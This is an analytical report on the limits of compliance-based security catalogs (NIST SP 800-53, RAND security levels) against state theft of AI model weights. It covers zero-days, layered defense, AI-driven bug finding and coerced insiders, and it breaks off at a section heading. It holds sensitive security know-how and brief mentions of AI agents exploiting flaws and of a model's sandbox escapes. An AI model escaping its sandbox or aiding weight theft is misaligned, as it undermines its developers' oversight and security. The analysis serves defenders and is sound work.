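# Limits of compliance-based security against state-level theft of AI capability

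## Control catalogs, state attackers and the claim that the first cannot stop the second

In compliance-based security, an organization protects its computer systems by choosing safeguards from a published catalog, putting them in place, and having an assessor confirm that it has done so. US federal agencies have had a common catalog since 2005. Policymakers and security specialists now urge AI developers to protect their most capable models this way, because foreign governments have good reason to want them. Critics reply that no such catalog can stop the strongest states. This reply combines several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

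### What a thief would be after

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good, and once training ends they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model privately. The developer's filters, its monitoring of users and its power to close accounts do not affect that copy.

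Much of the debate about protecting weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organization RAND. The study concentrates on weights, rather than on everything a developer owns, because stealing them lets an attacker skip the expensive work of training a model. Training takes a great deal of computing power, data and know-how. RAND cites estimates that it cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

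Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. They run to terabytes, so copying them out is at least conspicuous, and few uses of a model require anyone to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. Even so, RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

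Protecting a model's weights does not protect the techniques used to build it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat these techniques as a separate asset because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and cannot all be locked in one server room. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns the techniques can therefore catch up considerably without obtaining the weights.

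### How a control catalog works

The usual example of a catalog is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Federal information systems must use it, except for national security systems, which follow separate rules. Private companies can choose to adopt it.

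Each entry, or control, describes one thing an organization must be able to do. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, such as Access Control, Personnel Security and Supply Chain Risk Management. A base control may come with enhancements, which strengthen it or make it more specific. NIST compares the catalog to a toolbox, and nobody expects an organization to use every tool in it.

To select controls, an organization first rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (through unauthorized changes) and of availability, each as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings decides the category of the whole system. An AI developer that regards the theft of its weights as a disaster would rate confidentiality high, which makes the system high-impact even if an outage would matter little. NIST provides a standard selection of controls, called a baseline,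 for each category in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. The high baseline has 370 controls, including enhancements, according to myctrl.tools' online listing, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

An organization starts with the baseline and tailors it. It may drop a control if it records a defensible reason, substitute a compensating one, or add more from the rest of the catalog. When many organizations need the same adjustments, someone can publish them as an overlay. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, does this for programs that watch for disloyal or compromised staff. Two of its overlays cover an organization's ordinary systems and the enterprise around them, and two cover the insider-threat program's central hub.

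AU-4, a small control in the Audit and Accountability family, illustrates how a control goes from text to evidence. It covers audit records, the logs of who did what on a system, which a developer would need to notice a theft or reconstruct one afterwards. AU-4 requires the organization to allocate enough storage to meet its audit record retention requirements, and it leaves those requirements blank for the organization to fill in. If the developer writes "twelve months", the assessor checks whether it has allocated enough storage for twelve months of records. An optional enhancement requires the organization to move its logs to a separate system at intervals it chooses, which helps keep them confidential and intact.

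Assessors examine documents and settings, interview people, and test mechanisms. NIST (2016) describes how a control breaks down into smaller "determination statements" that an assessor, or a program, can check separately. For AU-4, two natural checks would be whether the developer has set a retention period and whether its storage can hold twelve months of logs. The assessor would read the logging policy and the storage configuration, ask an administrator how fast the logs grow, and compare the storage capacity with the log volume. A basic assessment looks at a representative sample of machines and records. For a "focused" one, NIST has the assessor add specific items that matter to the objective. The final file would hold a copy of the policy, an export of the settings, interview notes and a finding.

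Assessors check some controls using only documents and interviews. SA-1, for example, requires a policy on acquiring systems and services. According to an assessor's handbook from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the assessor should review the policy and related records and talk to the staff responsible.

A finding that the developer satisfies AU-4 is useful but narrow. If the developer had set its log retention requirement at seven days, a system that reliably stored seven days of logs would also have passed. NIST expects organizations to base such values on a risk assessment, so how useful the finding is depends on which attacker the developer had in mind when it chose them.

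After the assessment, a senior official reviews the security plan and the results and decides whether to authorize the system to operate. An official who authorizes it accepts a risk on the organization's behalf, and nobody in the process certifies that an intruder cannot get in. Monitoring continues after authorization.

NIST would have some grounds to object to the word "checklist" here. According to the summary of its assessment guide reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for auditors, but verify whether controls meet their stated goals. However, the organization states those goals itself. An assessor can establish that a control does what the organization's plan asks of it, but unless the plan asks for protection against a particular intelligence service, the finding has no bearing on that service.

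### How strong the strongest attackers are

"State attacker" is a loose term, and RAND replaced it with five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that can hold off attackers of that grade.

| Grade | Who it covers | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
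| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
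| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The definition of an OC5 operation includes money and headcount, but also infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Whether stealing a particular AI model would be among that handful is a political judgment, and a developer may reasonably plan its defenses around OC4 while remaining concerned about OC5.

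RAND claims less for SL5 than for the lower security levels. It defines SL1 through SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, or most of them, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. A written SL5 Standard came later, but developers are still some way from meeting it.

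RAND's benchmarks include existing compliance standards. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures of SP 800-171, a sister publication to SP 800-53. The SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the program by which the US government approves cloud services, which builds on the NIST high baseline. FedRAMP High is one of dozens of entries at SL4. Others include hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store, a security team that can find undisclosed flaws by itself, and four independent layers of defense. The SL5 benchmark raises the number of layers to eight. RAND regards meeting the high baseline as necessary but far from sufficient against a state's standard operations, though it adds that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

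Much policy writing now relies on these judgments, so it matters how RAND reached them. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists. From these interviews and the published literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. The researchers then asked how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and revised the scores through further rounds of comment and in-person workshops.

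The published scores are only loosely rounded averages. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and most commented on a minority of the vectors, so RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The researchers also overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise. The scores are therefore structured expert judgment, which is respectable evidence where the facts are secret, but they are not measurements. They are weakest for OC4 and OC5, the categories most important to the argument about states, because opinions converged much less there than on OC1 to OC3, where they converged well. When asked what it would take to reach SL4 and SL5, some experts said the SL3 benchmark would already stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

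The scores also apply to a victim with ordinary defenses, an average technology company at about SL1. Where an attack targets a specific defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they apply to a victim with that defense in place. A high score for an OC5 attacker therefore means that the attack would probably work against a typical firm, but does not show that it would work against one that meets the NIST high baseline. Support for that further claim has to come from the security levels, which RAND developed through rounds of consultation and, by its own account, not through a strict formulaic process.

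Secrecy probably leads outsiders to underestimate states. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-grade operations they knew of had never become public, which an outsider cannot check. The scores are also dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (June 2026) reported that AI systems as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capability much more broadly available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. RAND's grades count people and dollars, and capable AI agents let an attacker do more with both. The 2024 scores for the lower grades are the most likely to be too low now.

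### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the critics' case comes to four premises.

1. A control catalog lists known safeguards.
2. An assessment checks that the safeguards an organization has selected are present and work as specified.
3. The most capable states can defeat some safeguards that are present and working, or can go around them.
4. AI capability can also spread with nothing stolen, either through distillation (training one model on another's answers) or through independent replication (reaching a similar capability by one's own research).

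Critics infer from premises 1 to 3 that compliance is weak evidence of security against such states. They also infer from premise 4 that securing weights does not by itself prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it.

Premise 1 is weaker evidence against control catalogs than it seems, because a known safeguard can work against an unknown attack. For example, a server with no connection to the outside world resists attacks on many software flaws that nobody has yet discovered. The premise does establish that a catalog trails practice. NIST describes its controls as state-of-the-practice measures and revises them after public review, which keeps them sound but slow to change. An OC5 team, by definition, has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

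The argument depends mostly on premise 3. RAND observes that different kinds of attack vector are often independent paths to the weights, so extra spending against hacking doesn't make up for a gap in physical security or in the handling of staff. If ten separate paths led to the weights and the developer had a 95% chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all ten would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. (Real paths are not fully independent and nobody knows the true percentages, so this only illustrates how the chance of blocking every path tends to fall as the number of paths grows.) RAND also identifies eight vectors that its experts thought infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer whose experience comes from defending against criminals may never have prepared for any of them.

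History supports premise 3 only in part. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. These cases show that determined attackers sometimes beat well-funded defenders, but not how well each victim had implemented its controls. The same uncertainty applies to organizations that were breached after passing their audits.

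NIST accepts one version of this argument. SP 800-53B names several conditions that its baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded intruders, often working for a state, who stay in a network for a long time. Where these conditions apply, NIST says, an organization will likely need additional controls from the catalog. Offering the high baseline, untailored, as protection against a foreign intelligence service therefore contradicts NIST's guidance.

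NIST says that organizations can use the full catalog effectively against advanced persistent threats as well as traditional ones, and the catalog does contain controls that no baseline includes. In the full listing at myctrl.tools, for example, every baseline includes training staff to recognize insider threats, but none includes training on advanced persistent threats. The disagreement is therefore over whether a developer would be safe if it drew on everything NIST offers and tailored its selection with OC5 in mind. RAND thought in 2024 that it would not be. Its benchmark for SL5 goes well beyond the catalog, and it thought some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

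The strength of compliance as evidence of security depends on how much more likely a secure system is to comply than an insecure one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the systems that could withstand an OC5 operation would pass a high-baseline assessment, and so would 60% of those that could not. Someone who began with a 5% belief that a developer could withstand OC5 should move to about 8% on hearing that it had passed. If 95% of the systems that could withstand an OC2 attacker would pass, but only 10% of those that could not, a pass should raise a 50% belief to about 90%. Passing is therefore strong evidence of security against ordinary hackers but weak evidence of security against intelligence services. Failure is informative about both. In the OC5 example, it would lower the belief from 5% to under 1%, so even someone who accepts every premise of the argument against compliance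 has a good reason to keep auditing.

The conclusion about proliferation needs only premise 4, so it would hold even for a developer that had reached SL5 and never lost a file. If distillation and replication turned out to be slow and poor substitutes for theft, premise 4 would matter little in practice, but the conclusion about compliance would not change. People who conflate the two conclusions tend to argue that securing weights is pointless because it is hard, which follows from neither conclusion.

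### Three meanings of "beyond the catalog"

Critics often say that state attacks lie beyond the catalog, which can mean three things, each with a different remedy. The catalog may have no control that addresses the attack, in which case one needs to be written. It may have the relevant control, but in a form too weak to stop a state attacker. A longer catalog will not help then, and the developer needs stronger defenses and a way to find out how strong they are. Or the attack may take a route that never passes through the systems and information the controls protect, in which case no improvement in security controls can close it.

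A hypothetical developer that meets all 370 items of the high baseline perfectly can show which meaning applies. It installs every patch the day it appears, its logs are complete, and its administrators never take shortcuts. No such company exists, but assuming one rules out sloppiness as an explanation, so any attack that still succeeds is due to the list itself.

The catalog covers software flaws, but prompt patching does nothing about a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, because no patch exists. In this respect the perfect developer is no better off than a good one. Other controls in the baseline still help. The developer restricts how information moves between systems and watches accounts for unusual behavior, so an intruder who enters through a zero-day may still be blocked or detected. The controls are therefore too weak rather than missing, and the weakness is a matter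 of degree, since one zero-day may not be enough for the attacker to succeed. RAND calls for four and then eight independent layers because it expects a top state to hold many zero-days, although its experts disagreed considerably about how readily even such states can use them at scale.

The coerced insider, someone with legitimate access whom an attacker pressures with threats against the employee or relatives, is harder to classify because the problem has several parts. NIST acknowledges that its baseline lacks protection against this threat, which the developer could partly fix by adopting an overlay such as ODNI's. Some common controls are also too weak. Screening at hiring looks for problems in a person's past, which a coerced employee may not have, and access controls let the employee in because he or she is authorized. Requiring two people for a sensitive action, or preventing anyone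 from copying the weights in bulk, would help more because these controls work whatever the motive. Some targets are also outside what the catalog protects, such as the home of an employee's parent in another country, which no assessor will visit. RAND's SL5 benchmark partly addresses this by asking for personal protection of executives and of people who handle sensitive material.

Distillation mostly falls outside what the list protects. The confidentiality controls are meant to prevent unauthorized disclosure, and a model's answer to a paying customer is authorized. The imagined developer can serve a million answers to a rival's training program without failing a single control. RAND does count distillation among its 38 attack vectors, because it defined its subject as the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and its benchmarks include limits on how many queries one set of credentials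 may make. Such limits offer some defense, and an overlay for AI systems could include them. But they make the product less useful to heavy customers, so a developer can tighten them only so far. If the distiller uses false accounts, the identity and access controls do apply, and the complaint is again that they are too weak.

Independent replication falls outside the list. A laboratory that buys its own chips, gathers its own data and does its own research has no contact with the developer's systems, so the developer's controls cannot stop it. RAND briefly acknowledges this, noting that others can reproduce weights they cannot steal if they can assemble all the same ingredients. Fully independent replication may be uncommon, however. A replicator who is stuck would gain a great deal from a rival's techniques, and the catalog's controls do apply to those techniques because the developer holds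 them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, which the states with the best spies often have.

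## Undisclosed software flaws in the hands of top state operators

Suppose a developer's staff connect to the company network through a remote-access gateway, a device that checks who is logging in. An intruder could get past it in at least four ways. The intruder might have an employee's password. The company might have set up the gateway badly, for instance by leaving its administration page open to the internet. The company might not yet have installed a fix that the manufacturer released last month. Or the intruder might know about a flaw that the manufacturer has not discovered.

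A zero-day is a software flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. The name refers to the number of days the manufacturer has known. Published counts use a slightly broader definition that includes any flaw attackers used before a patch was publicly available, even if the manufacturer had just learned of it.

The distinction matters because a control catalog has good answers to the other three: strong authentication, safe settings and prompt patching. Many companies neglect these measures and are responsible for the consequences. In November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until November 24 to patch flaws that attackers were exploiting even though fixes were available.

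### What still works without a patch

Under a patching control, someone checks the installed software against a list of known flaws and installs any missing fixes. A zero-day is not on any such list, so an assessor who examined a gateway on the morning it was breached through one would correctly find it fully up to date.

Isolation, monitoring and least privilege can still block or expose an intruder who got in through an undisclosed flaw. Least privilege means giving each account and program only the access its job requires, so taking one over yields little.

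Limits on outgoing data suit weights particularly well, because the file is so large. If the only route out of the weight store carried one gigabyte a day, a two-terabyte file would take about five and a half years to leave. (Both numbers are invented, and the limit holds only if the intruder cannot change it, which is a reason to enforce it in hardware, as RAND's SL4 benchmark does.)

Google's threat researchers give much the same advice in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). They tell defenders to expect a compromise eventually, separate gateways and firewalls from critical systems, and monitor continuously, though they concede that monitoring does not prevent an intrusion. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's bug-finding program, supports the use of catalogs, arguing that the basic controls NIST and its British counterpart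 recommend matter more now because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

But the software that enforces isolation, privileges and monitoring also has flaws. Of the 43 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues found in business products in 2025, 21 were in security and networking products. Fourteen affected devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and gateways. Most such devices cannot run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers, so the researchers think the true number is higher.

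### How many there are and how long they last

States do not disclose which flaws they hold, so the best evidence on how long a hoarded flaw stays secret comes from a private collection. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits (an exploit is code that uses a flaw) from a group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the underlying flaws were still not publicly known when the data ended.

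Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery, with an estimated range for that average of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of them lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The researchers found no feature, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to show one.

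Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year. An agency holding 20 such flaws would expect to lose about one a year, which is easy to replace. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people looking for flaws to exploit may search in different places, and with different methods, from people looking for flaws to report.

Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, disputed the 6.9-year average. He told the technology site Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Brown was describing flaws for sale, and flaws bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average in Ablon and Bogart's data. A state that finds its own flaws and shows them to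 nobody can probably use them for longer than a state that buys them. These figures predate AI systems that can search for flaws at scale, so 5.7% is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

In Google's yearly count, Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They could tie 42 of the 90 to a type of user. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, state espionage groups used or probably used 15 of these, commercial surveillance vendors (companies that sell spyware) accounted for 18, and financially motivated groups accounted for nine. State espionage groups thus accounted for about a third of the cases with a known type of user, or a sixth of the total. Some of the spyware vendors' customers may well be governments too, which would raise the state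 share.

Groups linked to China used at least 10 undisclosed software flaws, more than any other state's groups and twice as many as the year before. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google team, told Cybersecurity Dive that these groups can draw on industry, academia and government for new ones. Google's team also describes a 2025 campaign, which it attributes to Chinese espionage, that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Source code makes flaws easier to find, so stealing it can help the intruders find new ones to use.

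The figure of 15 covers only flaws that someone caught in use, so it does not measure how many zero-days states possess. All 90 flaws now have patches, which means the count includes only zero-days whose useful life is over or nearly so. It shows that several states use zero-days every year, but how many they keep in reserve is unknown.

### What AI bug-finding changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more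 than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

The numbers have grown since. Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

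Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them, at least in open-source software, where unpaid volunteers often do the work. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws as of November 2. It had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software and knew of 629 patches. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in the public ledger of individual findings. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still unfixed.

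Some of the reports are also wrong or trivial. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, or 94%. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL program, examined 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Every false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real one.

The security writer Bruce Schneier is more skeptical about the model itself. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail to check. A milder version of this view has some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reports that the security firm AISLE got freely downloadable models to detect several of the same flaws, although its researchers first showed them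 the right stretch of code, and finding that stretch is much of the work. Schneier's view offers little reassurance about state attackers, because if ordinary models are nearly as good, attackers have had the capability all along.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates, that ran Claude around the clock to look for software flaws. One of its automated workflows examined network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major intrusion detection product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It had no access to Mythos and used ordinary Claude models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that two months later, CISA added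 a zero-day in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, to its list of exploited flaws after AI agents had used it to take control of a system.

### Shorter lives or more hands

If defenders find and fix flaws faster, a state's stockpile of undisclosed flaws should become obsolete sooner. But if flaws become easy to find, more actors can build stockpiles.

In principle, there are good reasons to expect undisclosed flaws to stay secret for less time. When attackers and defenders used different methods, they tended to find different flaws, which helped keep the rate of rediscovery low. If both sides now run similar models over the same code, their findings may overlap much more. The Firefox result also shows that flaws can be repaired at once when the company that finds them owns the code. An AI developer is in that position with the software it writes, but not with the chips, operating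 systems and network equipment it buys.

However, attackers can still use a flaw after it has been found, until someone confirms the report, writes and releases a patch, and the target installs it. A published patch may even help attackers who did not know about the flaw. Charrier and colleagues observe that the time between public disclosure and widespread use by attackers has been shrinking. Some flaws never get a patch, because the manufacturer no longer maintains the product.

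It is also unclear from the Glasswing figures whether defenders are finding the same flaws that states hold. The ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, but this count is not a reliable measure of rediscovery because many of them duplicated Anthropic's own other findings, as the company's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Garrity's September analysis found that attackers had used only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. This suggests that most of the flaws either were of little interest to attackers or were found in time, though a state could have used some of them without being detected.

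The evidence for wider access is more direct, since there are documented cases of small groups doing what once took a well-staffed agency. Even before AI, hoarded flaws sometimes leaked. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Nolan recounts how others used these tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, two of the most damaging on record.

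Wider access looks like the better-established effect so far. Shorter lives for undisclosed flaws are likely in some products but unproven in general. Even a large rise in the rediscovery rate would do limited harm to the strongest states. If the rate rose tenfold, from 5.7% to 57% a year, the agency with 20 flaws would lose 11 or 12 of them in a year instead of about one. It would still have eight or nine left, and it could use the same AI tools as everyone else to find replacements.

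### Why layers have to be independent

The arithmetic behind RAND's call for several layers of defense is encouraging at first. Take five layers, each of which stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets through all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that all five layers run on the same operating system, and that there is a 5% chance the attacker holds a flaw in it which opens every layer at once. The chance of getting through becomes

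0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05,

or about 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times worse. The 5% is invented, but the result does not depend much on the other numbers. With eight layers instead of five the answer is still 5%, and it is still 5% if each layer stops 99% of attempts. Only two things help much: making the shared flaw less likely, or having fewer layers depend on the shared component. If the flaw opened three of the five layers and left two intact, the attacker's chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

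Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal the problem, because a layer that would otherwise stop 90% of attempts still stops about 86% (95% of 90%) with the shared weakness. The damage comes from all five layers failing at once, so finding the problem requires tracing what they have in common.

A company's internal systems usually have a good deal in common. The company may manage all its machines with one administration tool, check every login against one identity system, and install the same security product everywhere. Attackers can exploit such shared dependencies, as in the well-known Storm-0558 intrusion, where a single Microsoft signing key gave them access to email at many organizations. The intrusion-detection product that the Chinese-speaking group studied could be another shared dependency, since a customer may run it on both sides of every internal barrier.

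The 90% figure is also questionable. A layer might stop 90% of the attempts a company sees in a normal year, most of which come from criminals who use the same methods on every target. A state team can buy the product and practice on its own copy until it has an attack that works. This preparation could make every layer far less effective against that team. RAND is therefore right to ask for independent layers at SL4 and SL5, but independence is the hardest part of that requirement to establish.

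### Most state intrusions have been ordinary

A defender of compliance can reply that all this concerns a rare kind of attack. When state intrusions come to light, the attackers have often got in through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a known flaw that nobody had patched. Ablon and Bogart thought that many, and perhaps most, offensive operations used known flaws. In a recent example from the September threat report, Anthropic tracked a group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked espionage team. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, including ministries and defense bodies. It automated much of its work with AI but got in mainly by phishing, or tricking people into granting access. It entered one North African government authority with stolen credentials and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

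The catalog has controls for all of that. Applying them well would have stopped many of the state intrusions on record, which is a strong reason to apply them. It is also evidence that defenders can stop some state attacks.

The public record of state intrusions is flawed evidence that compliance is enough. An attacker uses a zero-day only when easier methods will not work, because each use risks exposing the flaw and prompting a patch. According to Ablon and Bogart, attackers use zero-days against organizations that keep up with their patches, since known flaws are enough against the rest. The public record therefore mostly describes state attacks on victims with ordinary weaknesses, and is a poor guide to what states would do to a developer that had removed those weaknesses.

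In Google's data, attacks through web browsers fell to historic lows in 2025 after years of work on browser security, while zero-days in operating systems and business products rose. On phones, where manufacturers have made single flaws less useful, some attackers now combine three or more. Charrier and colleagues add that attackers may also have become better at hiding browser attacks, which could explain part of the decline. Still, hardening one part of a system seems to have made attackers work harder and shift to other targets rather than stop.

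How far an attacker will go depends on how much it wants the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 state intrusions used ordinary weaknesses, and that a well-applied catalog of controls would have blocked all 80. If the blocked attackers had no other way in, 20 intrusions would still have succeeded. If half of the blocked attackers had held a suitable zero-day and been willing to use it on the target, 60 would have succeeded. The lower number may be closer for an OC4 operation, which is one of a hundred or more that a top state runs in a year. An OC5 operation is by definition one of the few a state cares about most, so the state would probably use its best tools. A developer that excludes attackers with novel zero-day chains from its security standard, as Anthropic does, is in effect accepting the risk from OC5 operations.

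Full patching stops some attackers because zero-days are expensive, but their price may be falling. Ablon and Bogart found that an exploit's price came mostly from its scarcity and its value to the buyer, and less from labor. If AI makes zero-days plentiful, attackers will have less reason to save them for well-defended targets, and some who would once have given up at a fully patched gateway will be able to try one.

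## Insiders who are coerced, recruited or planted

A developer's gateway is designed to let its staff in, so they don't need a software flaw to get past it. In security, an insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organization's systems or buildings, including contractors and interns.

### Five kinds of insider

Insiders cause harm for different reasons, and the reason affects which controls can help. A careless insider means no harm but might leave a sensitive file in a shared folder. A disloyal insider decides alone to take something, out of greed, ambition, resentment or conscience. A recruited insider takes the job honestly and later agrees to work for someone outside. A planted insider was already working for someone outside before applying. US prosecutors have convicted people who helped North Koreans get remote jobs at American companies under false identities, so planting does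 happen. A coerced insider acts because of threats and may hate doing so. These categories can overlap, since someone who first cooperated for money may continue out of fear.

Screening at hiring works best against planted insiders, since it may expose a false name or an invented career. It also has some value against people who later turn disloyal or accept recruitment, because past dishonesty or heavy debt can be a warning sign.

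Coercion is hard to screen for, because pressure can begin years after hiring and can fall on someone with a spotless record. If a foreign government threatens an employee's parents, the threat works because the employee loves them, and a background check should not treat that as a fault. Repeating the check every few years does not help much, since a threat leaves no trace in credit or criminal records. An employer cannot rely on loyalty either, because a loyal employee may still put a parent's safety first.

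Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often states coerce, recruit or plant insiders at AI developers. Coerced insiders have strong reasons to keep quiet, whether or not they comply. Expert judgment is also more limited than it is for hacking. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study of model weights specialized in insider threats.

### Which insider controls the high baseline requires

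The NIST catalog has many controls that bear on insiders, but some are optional. The table draws mainly on NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020).

| Safeguard | Label | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening people before giving them access | PS-3 | Yes |
| Checking identity documents in person | IA-12(4) | Yes |
| Training staff to recognize insider threats | AT-2(2) | Yes |
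| Separation of duties | AC-5 | Yes |
| Watching accounts for unusual use | AC-2(12) | Yes |
| Comparing logs with physical records, such as badge scans | AU-6(6) | Yes |
| Comparing logs with nontechnical information, such as records of misconduct | AU-6(9) | No |
| Two-person approval of sensitive actions | AC-3(2) | No |
| Two-person approval of system changes | CM-5(4) | No |
| Two-person approval for moving or deleting logs | AU-9(5) | No |
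| Incident handling specific to insiders | IR-4(6), IR-4(7) | No |
| An insider threat program | PM-12 | Covers the whole organization and belongs to no baseline |

The required controls mostly consist of vetting, training and monitoring people. Separation of duties goes further by dividing a sensitive process among several people, so that the engineer who requests access to the weights cannot also grant it. But each person can still do their part alone, so an engineer whose job is to copy weights between data centers could make a copy under duress.

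Under two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization, the system will not carry out an action until two authorized people agree to it. This prevents theft by a coerced insider as long as the second person refuses. It is the most useful control in the table against coercion, but a developer can meet the high baseline in full without it. The approval rule has to cover system changes and logs as well as the weights, because otherwise one administrator could switch it off or erase the record of having done so.

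Tailoring can weaken the baseline further. NIST suggests that a small organization without enough staff to separate duties might instead audit more often, train people for their roles or screen them more strictly. This is sensible advice for preventing fraud, but stricter screening is a poor substitute when the threat is coercion, because separating duties works whatever the insider's motive, while screening depends on finding something wrong in a person's history.

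A developer can close many of these gaps by adding optional controls, and ODNI's overlays would help it choose which ones. But the overlays refer to Revision 4 of the catalog, which NIST has since replaced, so the developer would have to match them to the current numbering and text.

### How Google missed an insider for 19 months

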